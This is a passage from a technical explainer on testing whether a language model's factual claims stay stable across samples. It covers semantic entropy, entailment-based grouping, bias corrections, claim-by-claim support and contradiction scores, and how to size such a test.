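3. If the two answers entail each other, add the new one to that group. If it matches no group, let it start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability of each group.
5. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

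Suppose a tester asks ten times when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize.

| Draw | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1911 | Starts A |
| 2 | She won it in 1911. | Joins A |
| 3 | In 1911. | Joins A |
| 4 | 1910 | Starts B |
| 5 | Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Joins A |
| 6 | 1911, for chemistry | Starts C |
| 7 | It was 1911. | Joins A |
| 8 | 1911 | Joins A |
| 9 | In 1910. | Joins B |
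| 10 | The year was 1911. | Joins A |

Answer 6 entails answer 1 but not the reverse, because answer 1 doesn't mention chemistry, so answer 6 gets its own group. Sorting the answers this way takes 11 comparisons, each in two directions, while comparing every pair would take 45.

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this version *discrete* semantic entropy, and it needs only the model's outputs. Here the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

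H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

If the comparator had put answer 6 in group A, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy would be 0.72 bits. The same ten answers give an estimated disagreement rate of 51% (23 of the 45 pairs differ), which would fall to 36% (16 pairs) with answer 6 in group A. One borderline verdict therefore changes both the entropy and the disagreement rate substantially.

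### Using the model's own probabilities

If the software reports token probabilities, the tester can use them instead of counts. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The tester adds the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, then divides by the total for all groups so that the shares add up to one.

Suppose three samples are "1911", "In 1911" and "1910", with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The first two mean the same, so their group gets 0.60 / 0.70, or 86%, and the entropy is 0.59 bits. Counting samples instead would give that group two out of three, or 67%, and an entropy of 0.92 bits. With so few samples, the probabilities help because the model was less likely to write "1910" than the count suggests.

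Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token answer 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token, which treats those two answers as equal. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. Each claim's share then no longer estimates how often the model makes that claim, which a stability test must measure. In their experiments, the discrete version performed about as well, so a tester without access to probabilities loses little.

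The two papers also use different formulas for the last step. Kuhn and colleagues average −log p over the groups with equal weight, while Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first formula gives 1.20 and the second 0.33 (using natural logarithms), so their results aren't comparable. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the 2023 paper for introducing semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding" and derives its own estimators.

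### Where grouping breaks

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each group is safe if equivalence is *transitive*, so that whenever A means the same as B and B means the same as C, A also means the same as C. True equivalence of meaning is transitive, but a comparator's judgments may not be.

Suppose three answers date a church to about 1850, about 1860 and about 1870, and a lenient comparator accepts a difference of ten years but not twenty. If "about 1860" comes first, both of the others match it, so all three form one group and the entropy is zero. If the same answers are reordered so that "about 1850" comes first, "about 1860" joins it but "about 1870" doesn't, so there are two groups and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

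Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but write that it made no noticeable difference in practice, because most of their cases were clear-cut. That is plausible for trivia answers, which are often a single name, but less reassuring for rounded numbers and partial dates. A tester can shuffle the answers, group them again and see whether the result changes, or skip the grouping and report the share of pairs that differ in meaning.

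Looser rules make it more likely that one answer will match two others that contradict each other. For claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", even though those two dates contradict each other.

The comparator's accuracy also depends on the quality of the text. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. They checked 100 of the comparator's classifications by hand and found only 61% correct. A comparator that is accurate at ordinary temperatures may therefore be unreliable in a stress test that uses high ones.

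Even a small error rate in the comparator matters when the tolerance for disagreement is tight. If the comparator wrongly marks 5% of matching pairs as different, a perfectly stable model will appear to change its claims in 5% of comparisons, unless the tester corrects for the error.

### Why ten samples give too low an entropy

Entropy estimates from counts are too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss rare claims. If a model answers 1911 with probability 0.9 and 1910 with probability 0.1, its true entropy is 0.47 bits. In 35% of ten-answer tests, all ten answers will be 1911 and the estimate will be zero. The average estimate from ten answers is 0.38 bits.

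The shortfall grows with the number of possible claims. Ten samples can never give more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however many claims the model might make. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) illustrates the effect with 1,000 simulated draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes. Only 141 outcomes appeared, and the missing ones caused most of the underestimate even though their combined probability was about 5%.

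McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias of discrete semantic entropy on language models' answers. They sampled answers from five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, one of which had questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. The models' true semantic entropy is unknown, so the researchers used an estimate from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities as a reference. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples was, on average, below that reference.

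They then tried corrections from ecology, where researchers face the same problem in estimating how many species a survey has missed. In a simple one, the Good–Turing estimate, the total probability of everything unseen is roughly the share of the sample made up of things seen only once. In the Curie example, one answer in ten is the only member of its group, so the unseen claims have an estimated total probability of 10%.

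The Chao–Shen estimator uses this to correct the entropy. It first shrinks the three shares by 10%, to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each group's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a group of that size would appear at least once in ten draws, so that rare groups count for more. This raises the estimate for the Curie example from 1.16 to 1.45 bits. The correction depends heavily on the number of one-member groups, so a comparator that wrongly splits off single answers will inflate it.

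McCabe and colleagues' version combines the Good–Turing estimate with a second one based on how strongly the answers entail each other. It had a lower error than the uncorrected estimate for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, which is a clear improvement but still a large error.

Other corrections make different assumptions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a separate set of questions to learn a probability distribution over the number of possible meanings, then updates that distribution as new meanings appear. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the unseen probability by solving an equation for it. They tested the method on 72 artificial distributions with ten samples per trial. Its average error was the lowest of the methods compared whenever there were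 more possible labels than samples.

McCabe and Huang note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with low bias often vary more from one sample to the next. The share of differing pairs is safer for checking a tolerance because its average over repeated tests equals the true disagreement rate, provided the answers are independent and the comparator is accurate.

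### From 2023 to *Nature* and after

Researchers developed semantic entropy to predict wrong answers, and most evidence about it concerns that use. They usually report the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four language models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers per question and used about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA. On TriviaQA, the largest model's answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The table compares semantic entropy with two simpler measures.

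| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary entropy, adjusted for answer length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping by meaning helped, but not by much over ordinary entropy on these questions.

In *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six newer models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five question sets that ranged from trivia to biomedicine and school mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set, withheld any supporting passages to make errors more common, and had GPT-4 mark the answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The advantage over ordinary entropy was larger than in 2023, perhaps because these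 models answered in full sentences, which can vary more in wording.

The paper also describes confabulations as wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, and semantic entropy as a kind of consistency check across seeds. But an AUROC of 0.79 measures how well entropy predicts errors, not how accurately it measures stability. Some wrong answers are the same on every run, so even a perfect measure of stability would score below 1.

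*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 16 error detectors, including semantic entropy, under the same conditions on 17 datasets that also covered summaries, code and the use of software tools. How well a detector worked depended on the task and the model. Semantic entropy's score on short factual questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on code, where two programs can look different and do the same thing.

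McCabe and colleagues estimated how many different meanings a model's answers have, including meanings that didn't appear in the sample. Their two best estimates ranked above all but one of the other methods for detecting wrong answers without access to the model's internals. This suggests that much of the useful signal is how many different things the model says.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, write that several successors to semantic entropy are still sensitive to the quality of the grouping and to fluctuations in the model's probabilities. Their own method adjusts the probabilities and then computes a different entropy, −log Σ p². They report better results than earlier methods across 116 experiments, all on models with at most 13 billion parameters. Their entropy is also relevant to a stability test, because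 Σ p² is the probability that two answers agree. The entropy therefore rises with the disagreement rate, 1 − Σ p². With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.54, so the disagreement rate is 46%.

### How well the measures match human judgement

Predicting errors is an indirect test of a comparator. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, compared automatic measures with people's ratings. They took 50 questions from CoQA and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and drew ten responses to each from one of three small open models. They then had 2,976 people in the United States each rate five pairs of responses from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), for 14,880 ratings in all. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest rating before averaging.

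Two measures of word overlap (BLEU and ROUGE) and two based on embeddings (BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE) matched human ratings of single pairs about equally well. Their rank correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.71 for BERTScore to 0.75 for USE, where 1 would mean that the measure put all pairs in the same order as people did. Correlations were generally higher on CoQA than on real users' prompts. For the Llama model, USE's correlation was 0.91 on CoQA and 0.70 on the real prompts.

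The researchers also scored how consistent each response was with the other nine responses to its prompt. USE again did best among the existing measures, with a correlation of about 0.80, and semantic entropy did worse, but the researchers concluded that no existing measure was close enough to replace human ratings. USE's scores were sometimes far from the human ones. When the prompt asked for a unique dessert recipe, people rated the consistency at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while USE gave 0.63. When it asked what a sports player had become by winning, people gave 0.69 and USE gave 0.42.

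Wu and colleagues propose a measure that takes less computation because it needs only one response. For every token, it takes four measures of the model's confidence, such as the token's probability. It then computes the mean, sum, maximum and minimum of each over the response and combines the resulting 16 numbers in a weighted sum. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for USE. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because they fitted its weights to human ratings and did no such fitting for USE. The new measure also requires access to the model's internal scores, and it can't show which claims differ. They mainly recommend that researchers use human ratings more often, and on real prompts as well as benchmark questions.

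Human ratings of similarity have limits too. In a side test, the researchers showed 20 people some pairs of identical responses. Three of them gave one such pair a rating below 5, and one of those ratings was 0. The scale also differs from a test of claims. The instructions give "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" as an example of a pair that deserves a 2. These sentences contradict each other about the direction of flight, yet they are rated higher than two unrelated sentences. A measure could match such ratings perfectly and still score contradictory answers as moderately similar. Validating a comparator for claim stability would require people to judge whether both answers could be true and whether they answer the question in the same way.

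## Comparing long answers claim by claim

The comparators for short answers give one verdict on a whole answer. When an answer makes many claims, that verdict is misleading and doesn't show which claims differ. Suppose two biographies of Marie Curie agree on nineteen facts and contradict each other on the twentieth. An embedding comparator would probably rate them as almost the same. A test for mutual entailment would count them as different, just as it would two biographies of different people.

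Two long answers rarely contain exactly the same facts, so grouping ten biographies by mutual entailment would probably put each one in its own group. Their semantic entropy would then be the highest possible for ten samples, even if no biography contradicted another.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. Methods designed for short answers worked less well on long ones, even after adaptation. A likely reason is that a model's uncertainty varies from claim to claim, which a single score can't capture (Liu and Wang, 2026, *Think Through Uncertainty*).

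### From sentences to atomic facts

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an early method, compared long answers sentence by sentence to detect false statements without an outside source. The researchers expected that facts the model had learned would recur across samples and that invented ones would vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, totalling 1,908 sentences, and drew 20 more samples for each passage at temperature 1. Human annotators labelled 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. The researchers report that agreement with the other samples identified the false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

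A sentence can be right in one part and wrong in another. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed facts Wikipedia supported with facts it didn't. The paper therefore splits each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each give one piece of information. A model's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen reference source supports. When annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58%.

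FActScore measures correctness by splitting an answer into claims and checking them against an encyclopedia. A stability test can split answers the same way, but it compares the claims with the model's other answers.

### Support, contradiction and omission

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same prompt with different seeds, and pick one to check.
2. Split it into claims that each make one statement.
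3. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns with names and relative dates with actual ones.
4. Compare each claim with the full text of every other answer, and mark it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

Suppose the answer to check is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, eight years after her first. She had two daughters." It contains four claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, she won her second in 1911, and she had two daughters. The text doesn't state the year 1903, so the splitter has to calculate it from 1911 and the eight-year gap.

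For a claim c and N other answers, the *support score* is the share of those answers that entail the claim:

S(c) = (number of answers that entail c) / N

The *contradiction rate*, K(c), is the share that contradict it. The rest don't mention it, so the omission rate is O(c) = 1 − S(c) − K(c). The table compares the four claims with five other biographies.

| Other biography | Born in Warsaw | First prize in 1903 | Second prize in 1911 | Two daughters |
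|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw, Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. | Supported | Supported | Supported | Not mentioned |
| Curie was born in Warsaw and had two daughters. She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1910. | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. Her birthplace was Warsaw. | Supported | Supported | Supported | Not mentioned |
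| Warsaw-born Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1910. | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
| Curie, a mother of two daughters, was born in Warsaw. Her Nobel Prizes came in 1903 and 1911. | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Support score, S(c) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Contradiction rate, K(c) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Omission rate, O(c) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

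None of the five biographies contradicts the claim about the daughters, but two give a different date for the second prize. Counting only the biographies that support each claim makes the claim about the daughters look less stable than the date.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) uses the same support score but also counts the answer the claim came from. With five samples, a claim that no other answer supports therefore still scores 20%. A stability test should leave out the source answer, because it always supports its own claims.

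### When an omission matters

Long answers to the same prompt usually include different details. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, they sampled one answer to check and ten more to compare it with. Together, the answers to a prompt contained about three times as many distinct claims as a single answer, so most claims were missing from at least one answer.

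Researchers have handled omissions in opposite ways, sometimes within one paper. One version of SelfCheckGPT asks a language model whether another sample supports a sentence and counts a "no" fully against it, so an omission counts as much as a contradiction. Another version uses an entailment model, drops its "neutral" verdict and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one. This doesn't reliably remove the effect of omissions. If the model gives 96% to neutral, 3% to contradiction and 1% to entailment, the rescaled probability of contradiction is 75%, although the other sample almost certainly doesn't mention the claim.

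Bouchard and colleagues compared three scores for a claim: the probability of entailment, the probability of no contradiction, and the probability of entailment rescaled to leave out the neutral verdict. The plain entailment score best separated true claims from false ones in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On GPT-4o's biographies, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for no contradiction and 0.68 for the rescaled score.

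That result supports counting omissions when the aim is to find errors, perhaps because a detail that appears in only one of eleven answers is more likely to be invented. It doesn't show that omissions are a form of instability, since a model that mentions Curie's daughters in half its biographies of her hasn't changed its account of her family.

Other omissions do matter, such as a missing ulcer warning in advice to take ibuprofen. If one answer gives the warning and three of ten others leave it out, the warning's contradiction rate is still zero. A tester can allow for this by weighting each omission by whether the question called for the claim:

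D(c) = K(c) + w(c) × O(c)

Here D(c) is the claim's instability score, and the weight w(c) runs from 0 for an optional detail to 1 for something that every answer should include. Contradictions always count in full. The ulcer warning has a weight of 1 and an omission rate of 30%, so its score is 30%. In a general biography, the claim about Curie's daughters has a weight of 0, so its score is 0. If the question were about her family, the claim would have a weight of 1 and a score of 60%.

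The tester should set the weights before seeing the answers, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a missing fact wasn't important. FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of it, instead give every fact equal weight. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures only whether the stated facts are right, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer of them.

To catch a missing warning, the tester needs to split every answer into claims, or write a list of required claims and look for each one in every answer. If the tester checks only one answer and it lacks the warning, there is no such claim to check, and the answer may get a perfect score. If none of the answers gives the warning, the model is stable on that point but its answers are incomplete.

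A list of required claims also catches refusals, which FActScore and IUQ both exclude from their scores. Excluding them would hide a lot of variation in a stability test, since ChatGPT declined to answer 14% of Min and colleagues' prompts.

### From claim scores to a score for the answer

Averaging the claims' scores brings back the problem of the two biographies. If one claim in twenty is contradicted by every other answer and the rest by none, the average contradiction rate is only 5%. Bouchard and colleagues tried scoring each answer by its lowest claim score instead. This reduced the correlation with the answer's overall accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, but they note that the method may suit high-risk uses, where one unsupported claim matters more than the average.

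A test for contradictions should report the share of answer pairs that contradict each other on at least one claim. That share can be large even if each claim is fairly stable. If answers make twenty claims, and each claim is independently contradicted in 2% of comparisons, the share would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In practice, contradictions often occur together, which would lower the figure.

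### Three ways to score a claim

Besides comparing each claim with the other answers, Bouchard and colleagues tested two more complicated methods. One builds a graph linking each distinct claim to the answers that entail it, then scores how central each claim is. The other follows the approach that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. It turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and measures how well the replies agree.

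The table gives the range across the five models for the best version of each method. The last two columns apply the researchers' formulas for the computation required to an answer with 25 claims, ten other samples and, for the question method, one question per claim and six replies per question.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Comparisons | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
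| Compare claim with full answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 250 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 750 | 31 |
| Ask a question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 125 | 176 |

The simplest method was best or within 0.01 of the best in every case, so the graph's extra computation seems hard to justify. The correctness labels are somewhat noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them by comparing claims with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o agreed with it on 89% to 92% of the claims in a check.

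The question method fails when a question has several right answers. The researchers' example is the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Asking "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could correctly produce "comedian" on one run and "writer" on another. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away.

Bouchard and colleagues found that using more than five samples raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, and they recommend five as usually enough for detecting errors. But if 10% of a model's answers contradict a claim, five samples will contain no contradiction 59% of the time.

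### Splitting errors and reordered text

Splitting answers into claims works well on encyclopedic text. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one claim misstated the original answer, 13 made no sense without context, and the splitter missed three claims.

Advice may be harder to split because it often contains conditions. A splitter that turns "Take ibuprofen unless you have a stomach ulcer" into "Take ibuprofen" drops the most important part of the claim. Dropping "probably" from "The bridge probably opened in 1932" would also hide a change in stated confidence.

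The size of the claims also affects the result. Fan and colleagues mention "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan" as a claim that a model might fail to split further. If another answer gave the same year but a different city, the whole claim would count as contradicted, even though the year was stable. Splitting more finely can also distort an average, because a sentence that lists Katherine Ryan's five professions could become five claims and get five times the weight.

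The facts in another answer may be in a different order or spread over several sentences. One answer to a question about Curie might read, "She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903. The second followed eight years later." Together these sentences entail that she won her second prize in 1911, but neither does alone. A method that matches each claim with the most similar sentence would miss that entailment, so it's better to compare the claim with the full answer.

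Matching can also hide contradictions. Bouchard and colleagues tested a version that compares a sentence with every sentence in another answer and keeps the highest score for non-contradiction. An unrelated sentence doesn't contradict the sentence being checked, so it scores high and can mask a real contradiction elsewhere in the answer. This probably explains why the method's AUROC on the science and geography questions was only 0.48 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A search for contradictions should keep the lowest score instead, although one false alarm from the entailment model would then flag a stable sentence.

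### Claims that depend on an earlier mistake

One false claim in an answer can lead to others that fit it. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One described him as an Irish architect and included a fictitious firm, tower and two awards to match. All 11 claims in that biography were false, but three of the five biographies supported the claim that he was an Irish architect, so that claim received a support score of 60%.

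Fan and colleagues developed Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ) to detect such cases. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers them in a separate session without the biography. It then estimates how far each answer contradicts the claim and earlier claims. *Faithfulness* is one minus the average contradiction. Asked three times for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim's faithfulness was 1 − 2.5/3, or about 0.17. IUQ combines this with the support score and carries part of the penalty forward to later claims, giving less weight to more distant ones.

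The researchers tested IUQ on 50 biographies and 50 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts on subjects from art to science. They used six models and drew five answers per topic. The average AUROC rose from 0.833 with the support score alone to 0.864 on the biographies, and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. These gains are modest, but a control test suggests that the order of the claims matters. When the researchers checked for contradictions with later claims instead of earlier ones, results worsened for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

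IUQ's faithfulness score is a useful addition to a stability test, but it measures something different, because asking a separate question changes the prompt as well as the seed. A model could describe Byrne as an architect in every biography but as an engineer whenever it is asked directly for his profession.

Dependent claims also inflate the count of disagreements. If another biography correctly calls Byrne a car designer, it contradicts the claim that he is an architect and probably omits the firm, the tower and the awards, so one difference looks like several. A tester can mark which claims depend on an earlier one and count the whole group as a single disagreement.

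### The cost of comparing claims

The number of comparisons grows with the number of claims times the number of samples. Checking one answer with 25 claims against ten others takes 250 comparisons. Checking each of ten such answers against the other nine takes 2,250. Matching each claim in one answer with every claim in ten others, also with 25 claims each, would take 6,250. Bouchard and colleagues left that method out of their experiments because it requires so many comparisons.

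Comparing claims can use far more tokens than generating the answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, generating the five answers used an average of 1,331 tokens per topic and splitting them into claims used 2,906, but checking the claims against the answers used 135,597. IUQ's extra questions added about 47% to the graph method's total. A tester could use fewer tokens by checking only required claims. Checking five required claims against ten answers takes 50 comparisons, but the test would miss contradictions in optional details.

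Asking the model how confident it is in each claim would take less compute, but models tend to be overconfident. Bouchard and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than the support score at separating true claims from false ones. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes one way overconfidence can arise. A model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

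Their method, DINCO, has the model write alternatives to a claim and rate its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original claim by the total, weighting each alternative by how much it contradicts the original. In this example, the confidence falls from 60% to 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. On biographies, DINCO reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best competing method. But it averages the corrected confidence with a score for agreement between samples, so the tester still has to draw several answers.

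## Designing a test that needs only the model's outputs

A comparator is used to judge one pair of answers. To find out whether a model meets a tolerance, a tester must also decide which prompts to use, how to draw the answers, how many to draw and what result counts as a pass. None of this requires access to the model's internals or token probabilities, so the test works even on a model available only through a paid service.

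A full test has eight steps:

1. Choose prompts with one settled answer, and list what each answer has to state.
2. Set the tolerance, the comparator, the number of prompts and the rule for passing before drawing any answers.
3. Fix the model version, the provider and the settings, and match them to those of the product people will use.
4. Draw at least two answers to each prompt, each in a fresh session and with its own seed.
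5. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs.
6. Compute the share of differing pairs for each prompt, and average it over the prompts.
7. Correct the average for the comparator's mistakes, and put an interval around it.
8. Compare the interval with the tolerance, and check that the wording varied.

### Prompts, settings and sessions

The tester needs to know that a question has one settled answer, but not what the answer is. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a set of consistency tests, uses question sets with objective answers, a wide range of topics and little risk of having leaked into training data. Leaks matter because a model will probably repeat an answer it has memorised, which would make it look more stable than it is on new questions.

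The result can depend largely on the mix of easy and hard prompts. On a mathematics benchmark, Nalbandyan and colleagues found that 85% of answers were identical across seeds for the easiest problems but only 29.6% for the hardest, so a tester could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix. It's safer to draw prompts at random from real users' questions and keep those with a settled answer.

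Researchers disagree about which temperature to use in evaluations. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) recommend temperature zero and a fixed seed for most benchmarks, because the score then settles after fewer repeats. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature, because doing so can change the score itself. In his example of a true-or-false test, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one, and its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero. Miller's advice is better for a stability test, which is meant to measure variation at the deployed temperature.

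A service may also ignore settings other than temperature. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one setting for how much Claude 4.6 and newer models should reason. It now passes that setting on, so the same request could run with a different amount of reasoning before and after that date.

The provider can also affect the results. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions about compass directions, 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. They advise recording the model, version, service, settings, number of repeats and date.

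They also sent each question in a separate chat. If a tester asked the same question ten times in one conversation, the earlier answers would be in the model's context, and it might copy them. Memory features that carry information between conversations could have the same effect, so the tester should turn them off.

The simplest way to get independent seeds is to leave the seed unset. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, every request then gets a new random seed (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation is All You Need*). Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, complain that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting. This test doesn't need one, because it requires fresh randomness rather than repeatable output.

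### Estimating the disagreement rate

If a model makes claims m with probability pₘ, its disagreement rate on one prompt is

D = 1 − Σ pₘ²

The tester doesn't know these probabilities. But the share of sampled pairs that differ estimates D without bias, provided the comparator makes no mistakes:

D̂ = (number of differing pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of answers to the prompt. For the earlier ten answers about Marie Curie, D̂ was 51%, while putting the groups' shares into the formula for D gave 46%. The formula for D underestimates the true rate on average because it in effect also pairs each answer with itself, and an answer never differs from itself. The bias is a tenth of the true rate with ten answers and half of it with two.

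For a test of contradictions, the tester counts the pairs that contradict each other instead.

SCORE uses the same estimator but counts the pairs that agree. Its consistency rate is the share of agreeing pairs among five answers drawn at temperature 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, Llama-3.1 405B was the most consistent of the larger models, with 83.3% of pairs agreeing. It gave the same answer on all five seeds for only 73.4% of the questions. That percentage would fall further with more seeds, because each extra answer might differ from the rest. The share of agreeing pairs has the same expected value however many answers the tester draws, so it is better for comparing tests that draw different numbers of answers.

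### How many answers to draw

A small sample of answers can easily miss a rare claim. If a model makes a different claim in a share q of its answers, the probability that n answers all make the usual claim is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 10%, five answers all make the usual claim 59% of the time, and the tester needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different claim.

| Share of answers with a different claim | Disagreement rate | Chance that 5 answers agree | Chance that 10 answers agree | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a difference |
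|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 18% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 90% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The second column assumes that all the different answers make the same alternative claim.

Showing that a single prompt meets a tight tolerance therefore takes many answers. If the disagreement rate were 5%, the most common set of claims would have a probability of at most √0.95, or about 97.5%. The tester would need 117 answers, all making the same claims, to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

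Estimating the average disagreement rate over many prompts takes fewer answers per prompt than estimating the rate for each one. Suppose the tester draws one pair of answers for each of n randomly chosen prompts, and no pair differs in its claims. If the true average rate were D, this would happen with probability (1 − D)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on D of about 3/n, or about 5% with 60 prompts and 1% with 300.

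The usual error bar, D̂ ± 1.96√(D̂(1 − D̂)/n), has no width when the observed disagreement rate D̂ is zero, so the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise using this formula on small test sets generally. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which are easy to compute. For no disagreements in 60 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 6.0%. It is slightly wider than the 3/n bound because it allows for errors on both sides.

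Good models would also often fail a test that requires zero disagreements. The table gives rules for a tolerance of 5%. Under each rule, a model with a true disagreement rate of 5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The last column shows how often a model with a true rate of 2% would pass.

| Disagreements allowed | Pairs needed, one per prompt | Chance that a model with a 2% rate passes |
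|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The smallest test fails most models that are within the tolerance, so a tester who expects the model to be fairly close to the tolerance should plan for several hundred prompts.

The tester must choose the rule in advance. Someone who starts with 59 pairs, sees one disagreement and then extends the test to 93 gives a bad model two chances to pass by luck. A plan that allows extensions should use a stricter limit at each stage.

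### Counting prompts instead of pairs

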